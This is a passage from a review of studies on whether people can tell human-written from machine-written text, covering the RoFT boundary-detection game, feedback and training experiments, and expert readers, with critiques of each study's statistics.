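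The machine texts came from GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o and three smaller open models, Llama-2 13B, Gemma 7B and Mistral 7B. On a scale from 0 (certainly a machine) to 1 (certainly a person), every model's average rating was between 0.44 and 0.55. These ratings are slider positions, not accuracies, but on average readers did not lean clearly towards either answer. Ratings for the two models with around 7 billion parameters were no different from those for GPT-4o. In Brown et al., people recognised articles from a 6.7-billion-parameter model 60% of the time, so model size may matter less than it did in 2020.

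The study's main conclusion, that people can't tell human and machine news apart, has weaker support than the number of judgements suggests. About 98% of the texts were machine-written. If the judgements were split the same way, only about 46 of them concerned human texts, and the study could easily have missed a weak ability to tell the difference. The paper also says each person judged between 5 and 87 texts, which is inconsistent with its total of 2,318 judgements from 1,054 people, an average of only 2.2 each. This casts doubt on its finding that accuracy declines after about 30 texts.

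*Eroding the Truth-Default* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026), an earlier paper from the same project, analysed 918 ratings from 154 people and found that GPT-4's texts seemed far more human than those of any other model. That gap does not appear in the larger dataset. Yet both papers report the same correlation (0.35) between self-reported familiarity with fake news and accuracy at naming the source, even though the number of ratings had more than doubled.

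None of the 30 studies that Ramos reviewed was devoted to news articles. The closest were about texts such as social media posts and restaurant reviews. Two of the text results were clearly above 50%. Hungarian readers identified a story's author 66% of the time, and in an experiment with conversations, people who knew their partner might be a chatbot were right 85% of the time, compared with 52% for people who had no warning. The conversation experiment had only 21 participants. The review also has gaps, because Ramos searched a single database and screened only the first 1,200 of 22,541 results.

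The best evidence that some people can still recognise machine-written journalism comes from Russell and colleagues. In a design close to Brown and colleagues', they used articles from publications such as the Associated Press and the *New York Times*, and machine versions based on the same headlines and subtitles. The frequent users of language models who did well had learned which words the models overuse, such as "crucial" and "testament". They also noticed that reporters repeatedly write "says", while models more often use "notes" or "explains". Inexperienced people took any fancy word as a sign of a machine and wrongly expected people to make fewer grammatical errors.

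Even the skilled readers did better with some models than with others. One of the five caught 87% of GPT-4o's articles but only 17% of those by OpenAI's newer o1-Pro, because this reader relied too much on informal writing as a sign of a human author. Language models can now detect AI text well without special training. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, found that leading models agreed with a specialised detector on 93% to 98% of 1,000 newly published news articles.

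## Could people find where a machine takes over, and did they get better at it?

The studies so far asked people whether a person or a machine wrote a passage. In *RoFT*, Dugan, Ippolito and colleagues (2020) asked people to find the point in a passage where a machine takes over from a person, a task called boundary detection. People found the exact sentence more often than they would have by guessing, but they missed it most of the time. One group of students improved with practice.

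### A round of RoFT

RoFT ("Real or Fake Text") is an online game in which a player sees a ten-sentence passage, one sentence at a time. The first sentence is always human-written, but a language model may take over at some point and write the rest. The next sentence appears if the player answers "human-written", while answering "machine-generated" ends the round and shows the player where the real boundary was.

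A player gets five points for picking the first machine-written sentence and one point fewer for each sentence after it, down to zero. A guess before the boundary gets no points. If the machine takes over at sentence 4, a player who picks sentence 6 gets three points, and one who picks sentence 3 gets none.

The machine can take over at any sentence from the second to the tenth, or not at all, which makes ten possible answers. If all ten are equally common, a random guess is exactly right 10% of the time and earns 1.3 points on average. A player who always stops at sentence 10, without reading anything, averages 1.5 points but is still exactly right only 10% of the time, so exact accuracy is the safer measure of skill.

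### The pilot

In a pilot study, Dugan and colleagues paid 200 Mechanical Turk workers to play ten rounds each. The passages began with sentences from the *New York Times* and continued with text from GROVER, a model built to write news, so the pilot did not test GPT-2 or GPT-3. About a quarter of the workers failed an attention check in which the text itself gave the answer, and excluding them left 1,848 judgements.

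The workers named the exact boundary 15.8% of the time, which is low but clearly above 10%. On average, they placed it about two sentences too late. Dugan and colleagues take this to mean that good models usually fool people for only one or two sentences. But a habit of answering "human" would also make people late. Someone who called every passage human from start to finish would be 4.5 sentences late on average.

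Scores did not improve over the ten rounds, even though workers saw the right answer after each one. The best 5% of workers averaged 3.34 points and the worst 5% averaged 0.35, a gap of 3.0. Much of that gap could be luck, because guessing alone would produce a gap of about 2.4 over ten rounds.

### The main study

*Real or Fake Text?*, published in 2023, used data from 241 students who took an artificial intelligence course at the University of Pennsylvania in autumn 2021. They played for course credit, and some discovered that they could collect points by choosing the same late point in the text every time. The team removed all runs of five or more identical answers, which affected 61 students, and evened out how often the boundary between human and machine text fell at each position. This left 21,646 of the original 42,165 judgements.

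Students identified the exact boundary 23.4% of the time and averaged 2.08 points, compared with 10% and 1.31 points for guessing. In passages that contained machine text, they stopped on a machine-written sentence 72.3% of the time. This result is less impressive than it looks, because random guessing would give about 50% and always stopping at sentence 10 would give 100%.

The team also included some passages that switched to an unrelated news article. Students averaged only 2.75 points out of five on these, though the change should have been easy to spot. Guessing would earn about 1.3 points, so the overall average of 2.08 was roughly midway between guessing and the score for an obvious change.

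The table shows how scores varied with the text. A higher score means the machine text was easier to detect. All the machine text came from nucleus sampling, where p = 0 always picks the most probable token and p = 1 samples from the full distribution.

| Genre | Model | p | Average points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories | GPT-2 small | 0.4 | 2.26 |
| Stories | GPT-2 XL | 0 | 1.48 |
| Stories | GPT-2 XL | 0.4 | 1.65 |
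| Stories | GPT-2 XL | 1 | 2.50 |
| News | GPT-2 XL | 0 | 1.68 |
| News | GPT-2 XL | 0.4 | 1.79 |
| News | GPT-2 XL | 1 | 2.20 |
| Recipes | GPT-2 XL | 0.4 | 2.00 |
| Recipes | GPT-2 XL, fine-tuned on recipes | 0.4 | 2.18 |

Text from GPT-2 small, with 117 million parameters, was much easier to detect than text from GPT-2 XL, with 1.5 billion. This matches the trend that Brown and colleagues found across sizes of GPT-3. Text generated with untruncated sampling was also easier to detect than text generated with p = 0.4, presumably because untruncated sampling allows odd words.

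On stories generated at p = 0, students scored no higher than someone who always stops at sentence 10. This result is more surprising, since GPT-2 tends to loop at that setting. The team had applied a repetition penalty, which makes a model less likely to reuse tokens, and this probably removed the most obvious clue.

Fine-tuning GPT-2 XL on 500,000 recipes did not make its recipes more convincing. If anything, students caught them slightly more often, although the fine-tuned model was much better at predicting the text of real recipes.

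When students stopped a round, they chose a reason from a list or wrote their own. Bad grammar was the least reliable clue, averaging 1.78 points when students cited it. Errors of common sense, irrelevance, and contradictions with earlier sentences were the three most common reasons and also the most reliable, averaging 2.5 to 2.6 points each. Grammar was also a poor guide for the raters in Clark et al. (2021).

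The passages contained more clues than the students used. Kushnareva, Gaintseva and colleagues (2023), in *AI-generated text boundary detection with RoFT*, trained automatic classifiers on the same collection. On a slightly different selection of passages, the best classifier, based on the language model RoBERTa, found the exact boundary 49.6% of the time, compared with 22.6% for people. It came within one sentence 80% of the time, compared with 40% for people. The comparison favours the classifier, which was trained on many labelled examples and could process the whole passage before answering.

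### Did the students improve?

The students came from two sections of the course, which received different instructions and incentives. Group A played for 30 minutes with basic instructions and received two points of extra credit regardless of score. Group B received a guide with a list of common model errors, annotated examples and tips. They earned one point of extra credit for every 250 points in the game, up to two points of credit. A student averaging two game points a round would need about 250 rounds to earn the maximum.

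Group B's scores rose as they played more rounds (a correlation of 0.42), while Group A's did not (−0.06). *Real or Fake Text?* concludes that detection is a skill people can learn. But Group B had both the guide and the incentive, so the study cannot separate their effects. Group B also practised far more, averaging 148 usable rounds per student compared with 46 in Group A.

The correlation may also overstate how much anyone learned. Only students who kept playing contributed to the later rounds, and they may have been better from the start. Some students may also have learned to play the game better without learning to read better. A player who waits one more sentence before guessing loses a point if the first suspicion was right, but avoids a score of zero if it was wrong. Overall, Group B averaged 2.13 points and Group A 1.97, a small difference given how much extra help and practice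 Group B had.

An exit survey provides some evidence that the guide helped. Having read it was the best predictor of a student's score, but the relationship was weak, and students who read a guide may be more careful anyway. Students who knew GPT-2 and GPT-3 well did no better than those who had never heard of them.

Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman (2022), in *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed*, asked people whether a person or a language model had written short self-descriptions of the kind found on job, dating and home-rental sites. They tested the effects of feedback and money separately. People who learned the right answer after each job profile were right 51.2% of the time, and people who could earn money for accuracy in the dating test were right 51.6% of the time, neither much better than guessing.

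Again, the texts contained clues that people failed to use. Jakesch and colleagues had other workers mark profiles as nonsensical or repetitive, without asking who wrote them. The researchers classified a profile as machine-written if at least a third of these workers had marked it, and this rule was right 58.8% of the time. Participants who judged authorship directly were right 51.7% of the time, partly because they also relied on misleading clues. For example, they took long words as a sign of a machine, but most profiles with long words were human-written.

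This suggests that readers need to know which clues to trust, which Group B's guide tried to teach. But reading advice once may not be enough, since Clark and colleagues' short written instructions gave similar advice and did not significantly improve accuracy on GPT-3.

### Two conflicts with Clark et al.

Clark and colleagues found that GPT-3 was much harder to detect than GPT-2 XL. The RoFT team expected the same result when they ran an extra round with both models, but found no significant difference. That round had about 6,600 judgements, three-quarters of them on GPT-3. The average score across all genres and sampling settings was 1.60 points for each model.

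*Real or Fake Text?* attributes this mainly to the task. In the usual test, readers can use the whole text. In RoFT they see one sentence at a time and may stop before the best clues appear. The paper suggests that comparing the strongest models this way would take orders of magnitude more data.

The task is probably to blame, but the amount of data seems a smaller problem than the paper suggests. With 6,600 judgements, the margin of error on the overall difference is only about 0.1 points, while the gap between GPT-2 small and GPT-2 XL on stories was 0.6. A more likely problem is that scores had little room to fall. Players already score only 1.60 points on GPT-2 XL's text, and always stopping at sentence 10 earns about 1.5, so even a far more convincing model could hardly lower their scores.

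The players in the extra round also scored lower than those in the main study on untruncated GPT-2 XL stories, averaging 1.74 points instead of 2.50. If they were less skilled or less careful, any difference between the models would have been harder to see. The result is therefore weak evidence that GPT-3 was as easy to detect as GPT-2.

GPT-2 may have performed better in RoFT than in Clark and colleagues' study. In RoFT it continued an ordinary passage for at most nine sentences, a task that suits it well. Clark and colleagues' three-example prompt suited it less, which may have widened the gap with GPT-3.

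The second conflict is over genre. In RoFT's main study, recipes were the easiest GPT-2 XL texts to detect at p = 0.4, and stories were the hardest. In Clark and colleagues' GPT-2 experiment, the order was the opposite, with 62% accuracy on stories and 55% on recipes.

The RoFT team suggests that recipes were easy because each began with a list of ingredients. If a step calls for cream and the list has none, a machine probably wrote that step. Students gave common-sense errors as their reason in 26% of cases for recipes, but only 10% for news and stories. But the ingredient list can't be the whole explanation, because Clark and colleagues' recipes also began with one. Perhaps their untrained crowd workers, who paid more attention to style than to content, didn't check the steps against the list.

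But the order of genres changed even within RoFT. In the extra round, players scored only 1.36 points on GPT-2 XL's recipes, less than on its stories (1.61) and news (1.76) at the same setting. That made recipes the hardest genre, as in Clark et al. Recipes from the same model had been the easiest for earlier players, so neither study can establish which genre is easier in general.

A larger comparison of genres in *TURING*, by Kalashnikova, De Bufala and colleagues, supports RoFT's main result more than Clark et al.'s. In it, 214 people judged texts in ten genres, and half of the texts were machine-written. Accuracy was about 59% overall and higher for factual and structured formats than for more complex ones.

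### Is detection a skill?

A later experiment with GPT-4o gives better evidence that people can learn. Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025) tested 254 native speakers of Czech in *Learning to detect AI texts and learning the limits*. The team gave GPT-4o the first 500 words of human-written texts from many genres and had it continue each one. Participants saw about 100 words of the continuation next to about 100 words by the original author, and had to pick the human passage. Each person judged 17 pairs, plus three that checked their attention.

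The team randomly assigned people to see the right answer after every pair or to see only their total score at the end. Those with feedback were right 65.1% of the time, and those without it 55.4%. In the feedback group, the odds of a correct answer rose by about 5% with each pair. The other group did not improve. Because the assignment was random and nobody received a guide or advice about clues, the results are good evidence that feedback caused the difference.

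Feedback also helped people judge their own ability. Without it, participants did worst when they were most confident, and were then wrong more than half the time. They expected machine text to be stiff, formal and harder to read. Milička and colleagues found that people with feedback relied less on these assumptions.

Feedback worked here but not for the RoFT pilot workers, the students in Group A or Jakesch and colleagues' participants, who also saw the right answers. One possible reason is the format, since each pair let people compare human and machine writing on the same subject. Another is that GPT-4o may have a more consistent style than GPT-2, whose mistakes varied from one passage to the next. Milička and colleagues used a temperature of 0, which would have made the style more consistent still. They did not test whether people could apply what they had learned to a different model.

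Some people can become very good at detecting machine-written text without feedback from researchers. Russell and colleagues tested five frequent users of language models, whose majority vote was wrong on only one of 300 articles. These five were not typical users, because the researchers had selected them for their ability.

The team began with five people. Only one did very well, and that person edited model-written text every day. The team then recruited ten more people who often used language models and had professional editing or writing experience. These ten took a short test of five articles that most of the first group had got wrong. Five passed, and four of those scored at least 90% on the full batch of 60, so six of the ten did not qualify despite having the right background.

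The readers were selected for doing well on the first batch, which used GPT-4o, so that batch is biased in their favor. The other four batches used new articles and are fairer tests. The table gives the percentage of machine-written articles that the readers caught in each batch. By majority vote, the readers never mistook a human-written article for a machine-written one.

| Machine articles | Majority vote | Worst reader | Best reader |
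|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100 | 87 | 97 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 100 | 80 | 100 |
| GPT-4o, paraphrased | 100 | 87 | 100 |
| o1-Pro | 97 | 17 | 100 |
| o1-Pro, told to avoid known clues | 100 | 0 | 100 |

For the last batch, the researchers turned the readers' clues into a guidebook and told o1-Pro to write articles that someone using the guidebook would not detect. Four of the five readers still caught at least 87% of them. The fifth, who had done well on the first three batches, caught none. This reader was not told that the old clues had stopped working, and so had no chance to correct the mistake. The skill can therefore fail when models change, and the study tested only models from 2024.

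Using AI often does not seem to be enough on its own. Milička and colleagues found no relationship between how often participants said they used it and their accuracy, with or without feedback. Russell and colleagues looked for people who used models for writing, and one of their poor performers used AI daily for other purposes. Editing machine text probably gives people more practice at noticing its patterns than asking a chatbot questions does, although no experiment has tested this directly.

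Skilled readers have also done well outside English journalism. *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (2026) set out to find the upper limit of human accuracy, and its 19 annotators averaged 87.6% across 16 datasets in nine languages. Members of the public scored lower in an online quiz by Lancaster University (2026), where they tell human-written hotel reviews from machine-written ones, 15 at a time. By July 2026 their average accuracy was 64.8% over 7,066 attempts. They chose to take the quiz, so they may be more interested in the subject than most people.
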